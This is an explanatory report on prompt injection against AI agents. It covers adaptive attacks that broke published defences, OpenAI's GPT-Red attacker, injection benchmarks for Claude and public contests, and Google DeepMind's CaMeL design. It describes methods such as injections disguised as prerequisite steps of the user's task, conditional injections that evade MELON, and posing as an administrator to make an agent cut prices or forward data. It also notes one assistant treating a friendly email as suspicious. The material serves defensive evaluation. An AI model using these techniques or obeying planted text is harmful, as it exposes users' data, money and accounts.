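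OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against this class of attack and released it to all Atlas users. The updated agent recognised the email and warned the user, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. A spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections, according to the same article. We would expect the agent to block this example after training on that class of attack, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle the next class.

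OpenAI writes that the nature of prompt injection "makes deterministic security guarantees challenging" and that the problem, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It says it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. It advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to avoid broad requests, such as telling it to review their email and do whatever is necessary.

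Three months later, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) took the comparison with scams further. It reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories. Its example, which outside researchers had reported in 2025, is an email that looks like a colleague's follow-up on a restructuring. The email lists some ordinary chores and claims that the assistant has permission to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. The email worked on ChatGPT in 50% of tests with one particular user request.

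A filter that screens incoming text usually misses such an email, because nothing in the wording is obviously hostile. To catch it, the filter would need information about whether the meeting took place and whether the compliance system exists. OpenAI concludes that an agent's designers should expect some manipulation to succeed and should limit the damage it can do, as a shop limits the refunds one employee can approve.

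### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested how well published defences work when the attacker knows about them and keeps trying. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, chose ten defences against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve.

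All their attacks repeat the same loop: propose a text, score the result, keep the best candidates, and use them to propose better ones. They ran it in four ways.

- **Gradient attacks** use the model's internal values to calculate which changes of wording would push its output towards the attacker's goal. They require access to the model's internals and remain unreliable on language models, so Nasr and colleagues used them against only one defence.
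- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model on its own results. For each case, the model had 32 sessions of five tries, and it had read the method section of the paper that proposed the defence.
- **Search** keeps a pool of candidate texts. A language model rewrites the promising ones, using feedback on earlier attempts, and the best results go back into the pool.
- **Human attackers** took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each attempt.

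| Defence | Approach | Automated attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Mark trusted text in the prompt | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeat the user's request after outside text | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | Add an optimised protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Train the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
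| StruQ | Train the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model on attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter with a separate detector | Search | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filter with a separate detector | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Check that the model can still repeat a secret | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
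| MELON | Compare two runs of the agent | Search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences, but they are clearly far higher than the earlier results. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks with ready-made injections. When Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching against the same ready-made attacks, as few as 1% succeeded.

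Human contestants broke every scenario in a selection that the search program also attempted, while the program broke 69%. But a scenario counted as broken by the contestants if any one of them succeeded, so the result compares one program with many people.

### Why the first tests misled

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the model reads the request last. It is based on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from what the user wanted. Repeating the request helps against injections that tell the agent to drop its task and do something else, as the ready-made attacks did.

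The search found a different kind of text, which presents the attacker's actions as steps the agent must complete before it can do what the user asked. Repeating the user's request doesn't help, because the extra steps appear to serve it. Ayush Paul's fake login and the package Khan tried to get Claude to install through a bug report worked the same way. The original test result was accurate for injections that compete with the user's task, but it didn't cover injections presented as part of that task.

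MELON first runs the agent as usual and records its tool calls. It then runs the model again on the same outside material, but replaces the user's request with a harmless one, to summarise what the tools returned. If the model repeats a call from the first run, the user's request can't have caused it, so MELON flags the material as containing an injection. This catches ordinary injections because their commands don't depend on what the user asked for.

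An attacker can get past this with a text that works in only one of the two runs. The search found such texts in 76% of cases without any information about MELON. Given a full description of the method, it soon found a conditional injection, which tells the model to ignore the planted commands if its task is to write a summary. That raised the success rate to 95%. Nobody would have put such a condition in an attack before MELON existed, so testing it against older attacks was bound to make it look better than it was.

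Training a model on a fixed collection of attacks has the same weakness. MetaSecAlign learned to resist the patterns in its collection, and the search switched to other patterns. Nasr and colleagues note that in research on image recognition, training gave meaningful protection only when researchers generated new attacks against the model during training. OpenAI's method for Atlas is much closer to that than the three training defences in the table are.

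These tests arguably assume an unusually strong attacker. Nasr and colleagues gave theirs ample computing power and, for the filters, the detector's confidence score after each try. They say they were not measuring how hard each defence is to break. Testing against such a strong attacker seems right for a company deciding whether it can rely on a defence, but a poor way to predict how often the defence will fail this year. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were crude and repetitive, like the entries on a fixed list, and Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors as a useful but limited barrier against unsophisticated attacks.

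### Newer models and stronger attackers

Several papers in 2026 again tested defences against attackers that learn from failure. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, trained an attacking model that could see only the target's outputs, and found current defences still vulnerable across 13 benchmarks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways of keeping embedded secrets from leaking, with more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that depended on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But secrets are an easy case because the code can search for their exact text, which would not work for something like a resignation letter that contains no forbidden string.

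Designers of defences have also begun to train attackers against their own work. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a separate attacker for each defended model. The paper reports trouble reproducing a published automated attack based on gibberish, while its own handwritten injections in plain English succeeded 82 to 88% of the time on the same targets. An adaptive test can therefore also mislead if the attacker is weak.

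OpenAI responded by building a much stronger attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes this model, which OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as it had used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red and a group of defending models trained against one another. Training rewarded each defender for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it couldn't do well by refusing everything. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow trick, but a varied group forced it to look for each model's particular weakness.

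OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios taken from a public contest, compared with 13% for human attackers. The target was the older GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. In a more realistic test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It also cancelled another customer's order.

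OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Forged reasoning, which Ye and colleagues discovered independently, worked on GPT-5.1 about 95% of the time but works on GPT-5.6 less than 10% of the time. On the contest scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against GPT-5.6 succeed, though this can't be compared with the 84% figure, which is a share of scenarios rather than attempts. When Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 with attacks and types of task kept out of the training, it resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks. OpenAI also reports a failure rate of 0.05%, but only for direct injections.

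GPT-Red had finished training before GPT-5.6 began to learn from it. It could still revise its texts during the tests, but Nasr and colleagues' approach would also require training it against the finished GPT-5.6, which nobody had done. GPT-Red's low success rate shows that GPT-5.6 learned to resist this attacker. A successor trained against GPT-5.6 might do considerably better.

Google DeepMind's results suggest that the attacker's strength matters a great deal. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 copies of a model work together on each target, in eight teams that shared notes and a ranking of their best attempts. They wrote 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants the agent to make one unrelated but harmless tool call, such as recording a blood pressure reading while it books a tutor. To pass, a model has to ignore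 the instruction because of where it comes from, since the action itself isn't dangerous.

| Target | Broken by Gemini 3.8 Flash in 150 tries | Broken by Gemini 4 Argon in 150 tries | Broken by Gemini 4 Argon in up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
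| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 99% | 99% |

The percentages are shares of scenarios in which at least one try succeeded. When Argon attacked itself with the full number of tries, it succeeded in a third of the scenarios, but it would have looked immune if Gemini 3.8 Flash had been the only attacker. Argon was better than Gemini 3.8 Flash at making the unwanted call look like a step the user's task depended on, the approach that had defeated Prompt Sandwiching.

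Argon also did better when it kept a record of what had worked. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, it broke 65% of the scenarios with no stored strategies and 95% when it could add each success to a shared list and consult the list in later scenarios.

### What the owner of the target can do first

A low score on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of how a model will fare against an opponent who adapts. But the company that owns the model can run the same search before outsiders do and train the model on the attacks it finds. OpenAI counts its access to the agent's private reasoning as an advantage over outside attackers. Kurakin and colleagues measured roughly how much such access helps. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could read its target's reasoning, its success rate rose from 27% to 39% of scenarios against another copy of itself, and from 0% to 8% against Argon. Replacing the attacker with Argon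 had a larger effect, even with the reasoning hidden.

The owner's lead therefore depends largely on having a better attacking model than anyone else, which is why OpenAI keeps GPT-Red to itself. But outsiders can still attack with models whose weights anyone can download. Two of these, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, each broke Argon in about 3% of scenarios within 150 tries.

Training also covers only the attacks that the search finds. OpenAI had trained its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement, yet GPT-Red still found working attacks on every model up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red has had less training with image-based attacks and with attacks spread over several turns of conversation, so GPT-5.6 may be weaker against those attacks. A search that finds no attacks is only weak evidence that a model is secure, because an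 evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it.

Most companies that deploy agents don't own the model. Cline could have attacked its own triage agent before putting it online, as Khan did with a copy, but it couldn't have retrained Claude, only changed what the agent was allowed to do. Such changes, and filters around the model, may matter more than the table of broken scenarios implies, because Kurakin and colleagues had switched off Google's protections outside the model. In a smaller comparison, they left those protections on and used 80 AgentDojo scenarios. GLM-5.3 broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6 of them within 25 tries, compared with about 89% of scenarios within 150 tries in the main test. The number of tries and the attacker's goals also differed, so the protections can't explain the whole difference.

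## What near-zero success rates show: tests of Claude and open contests

In the summer of 2026, several tests of Anthropic's Claude models recorded very few successful injections, or none. Designers had also reported near-zero rates for most of the twelve defences that adaptive attackers broke in 2025, so a low rate needs examining before anyone relies on it. The number of different attacks the testers tried matters most, and it is usually far smaller than the number of attempts they count.

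### From one system card to the next

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, a report on the tests it ran before release. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the model's results on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company that also runs contests in breaking AI systems. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with a single strong attack, 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Competitors such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did worse, with attack success rates as high as 92%.

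The February 2026 results for Opus 4.6 varied widely with the kind of work the agent was doing. According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, with extended time to reason, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of a breach within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, released the same month, the reported success rates in computer use are 8% for a first attempt and 50% for unlimited attempts.

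In June Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5 partly with a new injection benchmark. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news site, Anthropic replaced the old benchmark because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score on it. Anthropic developed the new one with Gray Swan, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. It has 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and screen control, and 1,130 stored attacks. Anthropic probably used it again for Claude Opus 5 in July.

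Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated 24 July:

| Model | At least one success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

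Attacks on this benchmark succeeded about a tenth as often against Opus 5 as against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had reported only in June that Mythos 5 had the best result on a Gray Swan benchmark. The attack success rate fell from 33.6% for Opus 4.5 (ten attempts) to 2.0% for Opus 5 (fifteen attempts), but those figures come from two different benchmarks, so it is unclear from them how much of the drop is due to the model. In a like-for-like comparison, the rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

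Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. It also cautions that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. As an agent in Claude Code and in computer use, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users at the lowest rate of the models tested, which is a separate weakness from prompt injection. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) seven weeks later. At this pace, most published rates describe a model that its maker has replaced or is about to replace.

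### Attacks collected in public contests

Gray Swan collects attacks by paying people to find them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest, in which participants tried to make agents break their rules in many ways, such as writing malicious code and spreading misinformation. In one example of a direct attack, a user persuades a medical assistant to call a tool and disclose another patient's records.

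The newer Indirect Prompt Injection Arena covers only indirect attacks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the company Reflection, Gray Swan held six rounds between the end of 2025 and August 2026. Participants try to cause irreversible harm, such as a data leak, deleted files or an unwanted payment.

In one three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes, 464 participants made more than 240,000 attempts. A little over 8,000 succeeded, or about one in thirty. To count as a success, an attack had to make the agent carry out the harmful action within one turn. The agent's final reply also had to meet conditions set for the scenario, such as not revealing to the user what had happened. Against the most resistant model, about 0.5% of attempts succeeded.

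These rates mix beginners' first guesses with experts' finished work, so they probably understate what an expert can do. The stored attack texts are more useful than the rates, because anyone who has them can try them on the next model. TechFeed describes the benchmark's 1,130 attacks as widely applicable, so a benchmark score largely measures transfer, which is how often a text that fooled one model also fools another.

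Transfer evidently depends a great deal on the model being attacked. Within 15 attempts, the same collection of attacks succeeded in about 20% of cases against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% against Opus 5. Korgul and colleagues found that transfer also depends on which model the text fooled first. An attack collected before Opus 5 existed can't have been written to target it. The 2.0% shows that the stored attacks transfer poorly to Opus 5, but it is much weaker evidence of what a skilled person could do after three weeks of working on Opus 5 alone.

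The score also rests on only 28 scenarios. If they count equally, each makes up 3.6% of the total. Opus 5's 2.0% could come from a slight weakness in every scenario, or from a single scenario in which at least one of 15 attempts succeeds 56% of the time, while no attack works in the other 27. In the second case, a company whose product resembles the weak scenario would face a much higher risk than 2.0%.

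Gray Swan has since organised a three-week bounty for injections against production agents, where the model runs inside the software customers use. The *Beam* report describes it as the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind, though Reflection is one of the sponsors. Results from such a contest should be a better guide to deployed products than benchmark scores are, because participants can target the current model and have to get past the protections around it.

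### How the odds grow with repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and no attempt affects another. All *k* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is

*P*(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If *p* is 8%, the first-attempt rate reported for Sonnet 4.6, the chance of at least one success is 57% in ten attempts (1 − 0.92<sup>10</sup>) and more than 98% in fifty. The first email will probably fail, but that matters little to an attacker who can send more for free.

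But the rate reported for Sonnet 4.6 stopped at 50% even with unlimited attempts. Under the formula it should have climbed towards 100%. Other published results for Claude also fall short of the formula:

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's older benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's older benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
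| Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The likely reason is that some scenarios are easier to break than others. If half of them can't be broken and each attempt on the other half works 16% of the time, the average for a first attempt is 8%, as before. Ten attempts would break 83% of the weak half, or 41% of all scenarios. Further attempts would bring the total close to 50%, but no higher.

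The ceiling roughly measures how many scenarios are vulnerable to the attacks in the test, which can't be worked out from the first-attempt rate. For Opus 4.5, if 63% of scenarios are breakable and each attempt on them works 7.5% of the time, the expected success rates for one, ten and a hundred attempts are 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly the published ones. Real scenarios surely don't divide neatly into breakable and unbreakable, and it isn't hard to fit three results with two adjustable numbers. Still, using a single *p* for all scenarios gives rates far from the published ones.

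Any variation between scenarios makes the combined rate lower than the formula's estimate, since the attacker wastes attempts on scenarios that resist everything. But the estimate can also be too low, because an attacker who revises the text after each failure has a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first.

The average over scenarios may be the wrong number for a company with one product, because its agent might belong to the half that never breaks or the half that breaks within a day. An attacker may be able to find out which by practising on a copy, as Khan did with Cline's triage agent.

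### What 720 failures can rule out

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve commands before running them. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to approve them instead. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It has also published tests of both human reviewers and the classifier.

The study of human reviewers, which Willison describes, involved 1,053 paid developers. Partway through each session, researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The developers didn't know which behaviour was being tested. Only 13.6% refused the command, whereas Anthropic says auto mode would have blocked 89% of such actions.

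With so many participants, chance is unlikely to have moved the 13.6% by more than about two percentage points. People paid to take part in a study may be less careful than developers protecting their own work, but even if three times as many would refuse at work, auto mode would still stop far more dangerous commands. Willison finds the result plausible, because people who must click "OK" every few steps stop reading. This is a problem for any product that relies on a confirmation request as its last defence, as OpenAI's browser agent does before it sends an email. Auto mode isn't safe either, since it would still let through about one dangerous command in nine.

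Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to attack coding agents with prompt injections. The testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and the software versions available on 17 July. Willison reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes the Opus 5 result as 72 scenarios run ten times each. That makes 720 attempts on Opus 5 alone, so each of the three models probably faced 720.

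No successes in 720 attempts doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians usually take as an upper bound the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −2.996. For 720 attempts the bound is 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker with a hundred independent attempts would succeed at least once about a third of the time. The bound is the highest rate consistent with the data at 95% confidence, and the true rate may be much lower.

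However, the ten runs of each scenario are not independent, because a model that ignores a planted instruction once will probably ignore it again. If all ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the test would contain only 72 independent observations. The bound would then be 3/72, so up to about 4% of scenarios might be vulnerable, and an attacker who found one of them would succeed every time.

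The truth is probably in between. With *m* runs per scenario and a correlation of *ρ* between those runs, the effective number of observations is

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

If the correlation *ρ* is 0.5, the 720 attempts provide as much information as about 131 independent ones, and the upper bound on the success rate is 2.3%. A test with no successes gives no way to estimate *ρ*, so readers have to assume a value. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 0% success rate across 129 scenarios. The upper bound there is also about 2.3% if the scenarios are independent, and higher if they are correlated.

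A rate of zero is compatible with a classifier that misses 11% of dangerous commands, because an attack succeeds only if the model is fooled into proposing such a command and the classifier then misses it. With an 11% miss rate, the overall success rate stays below 0.4% as long as the model is fooled in fewer than about 4% of attempts.

All these bounds account only for sampling error. They assume that future attacks will resemble the 72 scenarios, but a real attacker will look for whatever the testers left out. Willison describes one possible attack, in which a package's instructions include using a second package to fetch some files before running the tests, and the second package steals data. Each step looks like ordinary work, much like the request in Khan's bug report. Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could catch this, and he wants more independent tests before he believes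 Anthropic has solved the problem. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code in auto mode that worked in most of his runs.

### Six thousand emails to one assistant

Fernando Irarrázaval gave an OpenClaw assistant named Fiu a mailbox and a file of secrets, then invited the public to extract the secrets by email. Willison (2026) reports that about 2,000 people made some 6,000 attempts and nobody succeeded. Running the model cost Irarrázaval $500, and Google suspended the account because it received so many emails.

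By the rule for zero successes, 6,000 independent failures would put the rate below 0.05%. But all those emails went to the same agent, with the same secrets and instructions, so the contest is good evidence about Fiu but fairly weak evidence about other assistants. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6. When that model was tested operating a computer through the screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. The attacks also differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they make it hard to credit the contest's result to the model alone.

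Fiu had some advantages that a working assistant would lack. Its instructions named the file contestants were after and told it never to reveal the contents, run commands from emails or send data out. Irarrázaval knew what the attackers wanted, whereas a company can't list every harmful thing a stranger might ask for. At first Fiu was also told not to send email without his approval, so contestants learned much less from a failure than those in Nasr and colleagues' contest.

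The contest counted leaks but didn't measure how useful Fiu was. An assistant that deleted every email unread would also have leaked nothing. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, recalls that one person sent Fiu a screenshot about the project's ranking on Hacker News. Fiu thanked the sender but said the congratulations could be an attempt to build rapport before asking for sensitive information. That suspicion was reasonable in this mailbox, but it would soon annoy honest correspondents.

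Irarrázaval thinks nobody succeeded probably because the agent used Anthropic's most capable model at the time. He would like to repeat the contest with weaker models to find where attacks begin to work. He also thinks a patient attacker who exchanges twenty emails with the agent is more dangerous than one who sends twenty variations at once.

Willison takes the result as a sign that training against injections is working, which matches his own experience with recent models. He still wouldn't deploy an agent where one successful injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attacks don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. After Anthropic published its results for auto mode, he wrote that he was putting more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if someone tricked them.

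## CaMeL: limiting what a deceived agent can do

Training makes a model harder to fool, but a persistent attacker may still find a text that works. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), assumes that this will happen. It leaves the language models unchanged and puts ordinary software around them, so that a model that falls for an injection has little power to act on it.

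### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed dividing an assistant between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees text written by strangers. The quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. When it summarises an email, the software stores the summary under a label, which the privileged model can use to display the summary without seeing the words.

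In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python before any tool runs. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then executes the program, calls the tools and stores the results as variables. It attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value to record where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A value derived from other values inherits their restrictions. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, its inputs and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

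### Sending Bob a document

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through the designers' own example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes. Suppose that somebody with access to the notes has added a line telling AI assistants to forward the user's whole inbox to an outside address. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

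1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a program that finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and emails it.
2. The interpreter fetches the notes and tags them as untrusted. The privileged model doesn't see them.
3. The interpreter passes the notes to the quarantined model and asks for the document's name and the address. The quarantined model reads the planted line, but it can only return values. For the address, the interpreter accepts only text in the form of an email address.
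4. The interpreter stores both answers with the tags of the notes, and fetches the document.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the policy on recipients.

The inbox stays where it is, because the program contains no line that forwards it and nothing in the notes can add one.

An attacker who understood the design would instead give their own address in the notes as Bob's new one. The quarantined model would return that address, and the program would email the document to the attacker while still following its plan. Debenedetti and colleagues found this flaw in Willison's original pattern and added the tags to deal with it. The tags show that the address came from the notes, but not whether it is Bob's. A policy can allow the email if the user already trusts the address and otherwise require the user's approval. The user would get the same request if Bob really had changed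 his address, so the protection then depends on how carefully the user checks.

The attacker could also change the document's name, so that the real Bob receives the wrong file. A policy that checks who may read each file would stop this only if Bob isn't allowed to read that file.

CaMeL doesn't protect the content of an answer. If the user had asked only for a summary of the notes, a planted line could have made the summary false. In the hotel example, CaMeL would have kept the booking confirmation in the mailbox, because a program for comparing hotels doesn't need to send email. But a hotelier's hidden recommendation could still have put his hotel at the top of the comparison.

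### What the guarantee covers

The plan gives CaMeL what *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity. Only the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions, determine which tool calls are possible and in what order. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the program the interpreter takes, but it can't add a branch. This holds however persuasive the text is, so an attacker can't break it by rewriting an injection many times, which is how Nasr and colleagues broke other defences.

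The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the user's request is genuine. Tallam and Miller (2025) object in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that an attacker could trick someone into submitting a malicious prompt. For example, Oasis Security described a link that opened a Claude chat with hidden instructions already in the message box. CaMeL also trusts the output of some tools, so an attacker who can write to one of those tools would get around it.

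Somebody also has to write the policies correctly. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports a simple mistake in a policy check for a different system. The check looked for fields with singular names such as "recipient", but the fields in the test's email tool were "recipients", "cc" and "bcc".

CaMeL must also track data correctly. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found ways for secrets to leak despite CaMeL's tags. In a simplified example, a program sets a variable called "rich" to true and changes it to false if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret, even though its value reveals something about the balance. The program can then leak that information by sending an email only if "rich" is true. Another leak comes from CaMeL's retry loop, which runs outside the interpreter. Each time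 a policy blocks an attempt, the failure can reveal one bit, and repeated attempts could reveal a whole secret.

Both leaks seem hard to exploit, because they need a program with an unusual structure and the attacker doesn't write the program. Garby and colleagues mention a more worrying fault in a footnote. When an untrusted value was inserted into a longer piece of text, CaMeL treated the value as trusted. Ordinary programs insert values into text all the time, for example when they put a name into a message. A programmer can fix such a fault, but it shows that CaMeL's guarantee applies to the design and not automatically to the code.

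Policies of this kind cannot stop every attack. In one test, a user asks the agent to read a bill and pay it as instructed, but an attacker has replaced the bill with a false one. The agent does exactly what the user asked. The interpreter could prevent the payment only by forbidding all payments based on the contents of files, which would make the task impossible. Debenedetti and colleagues say CaMeL is not meant to stop this attack.

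### Results on AgentDojo

The usual test for such designs is AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in four settings: an office workspace, Slack messaging, banking and travel. It has 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attack goals. Pairing each task with every attack goal in the same setting gives 949 combinations, though some studies use an edition with 629. A good defence should stop the attacks while letting the agent finish the ordinary tasks.

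In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they compared its published figures with their own for an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a run of CaMeL's released code, adapted to the paper's own test. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks both with and without its policies.

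| Test | Ordinary tasks solved | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, GPT-4o, no defence | 83.0% | 57.7% |
| All tasks, GPT-4o, CaMeL (published figures) | 53.6% | 0% |
| All tasks, CaMeL (SecureClaw's run) | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
| Banking, GPT-5.2, CaMeL without policies | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| Banking, GPT-5.2, CaMeL with policies | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5, CaMeL without policies | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
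| Banking, MiMo-v2.5, CaMeL with policies | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

CaMeL stopped every attack in these tests with its policies on, but it also solved far fewer ordinary tasks. Tallam and Miller cite a higher completion rate for CaMeL, 67%, but don't name the model. SecureClaw's own system solved 59 of the 97 tasks, compared with CaMeL's 29. In the published comparison, CaMeL did better than the undefended GPT-4o when attacks were present, finishing 54.5% of users' tasks compared with 50.0%.

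CaMeL also costs more to run. In Debenedetti and colleagues' own measurements, it uses a median of 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an agent without it. Tallam and Miller estimate that a request involving ten emails could take more than ten seconds. The quarantined model can be small and cheap, though, because extracting an address is easier than writing a program. It could run on the user's computer, which would keep the emails' contents from the company that supplies the privileged model.

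In the banking runs without policies, only 5 of 622 completed attacks succeeded. Turning the policies on stopped those five but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The benchmark may understate the policies' value, however. Garby and colleagues point out that about two thirds of the banking combinations require the agent to use a tool that the plan for the user's task would never include, and few of the attacks seem designed with CaMeL in mind. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would plant a false account number in a document the program was already going to read, and only a policy could catch that.

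Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that AgentDojo's attacks are too weak to distinguish between defences. Their own defence, a second model that removes suspicious instructions from tool results, also reduced successful attacks to zero, and the agent still solved 74.1% of the ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues recorded no successful attacks on GPT-5.5 in their version of the benchmark, even without CaMeL. CaMeL's result of zero successful attacks is therefore no longer remarkable. But unlike a filter or a well-trained model, CaMeL offers a reason to expect part of its protection to hold against attacks nobody has tried yet.

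### Extensions to screens and groups of agents

CaMeL's planner has to predict roughly what the agent will find. That is difficult when the agent operates a computer through the screen, because each click depends on what appears. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model writes branches for many possible screens, and a quarantined model checks which one applies. The plans averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks, and about half of each plan was fallback steps that never ran. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

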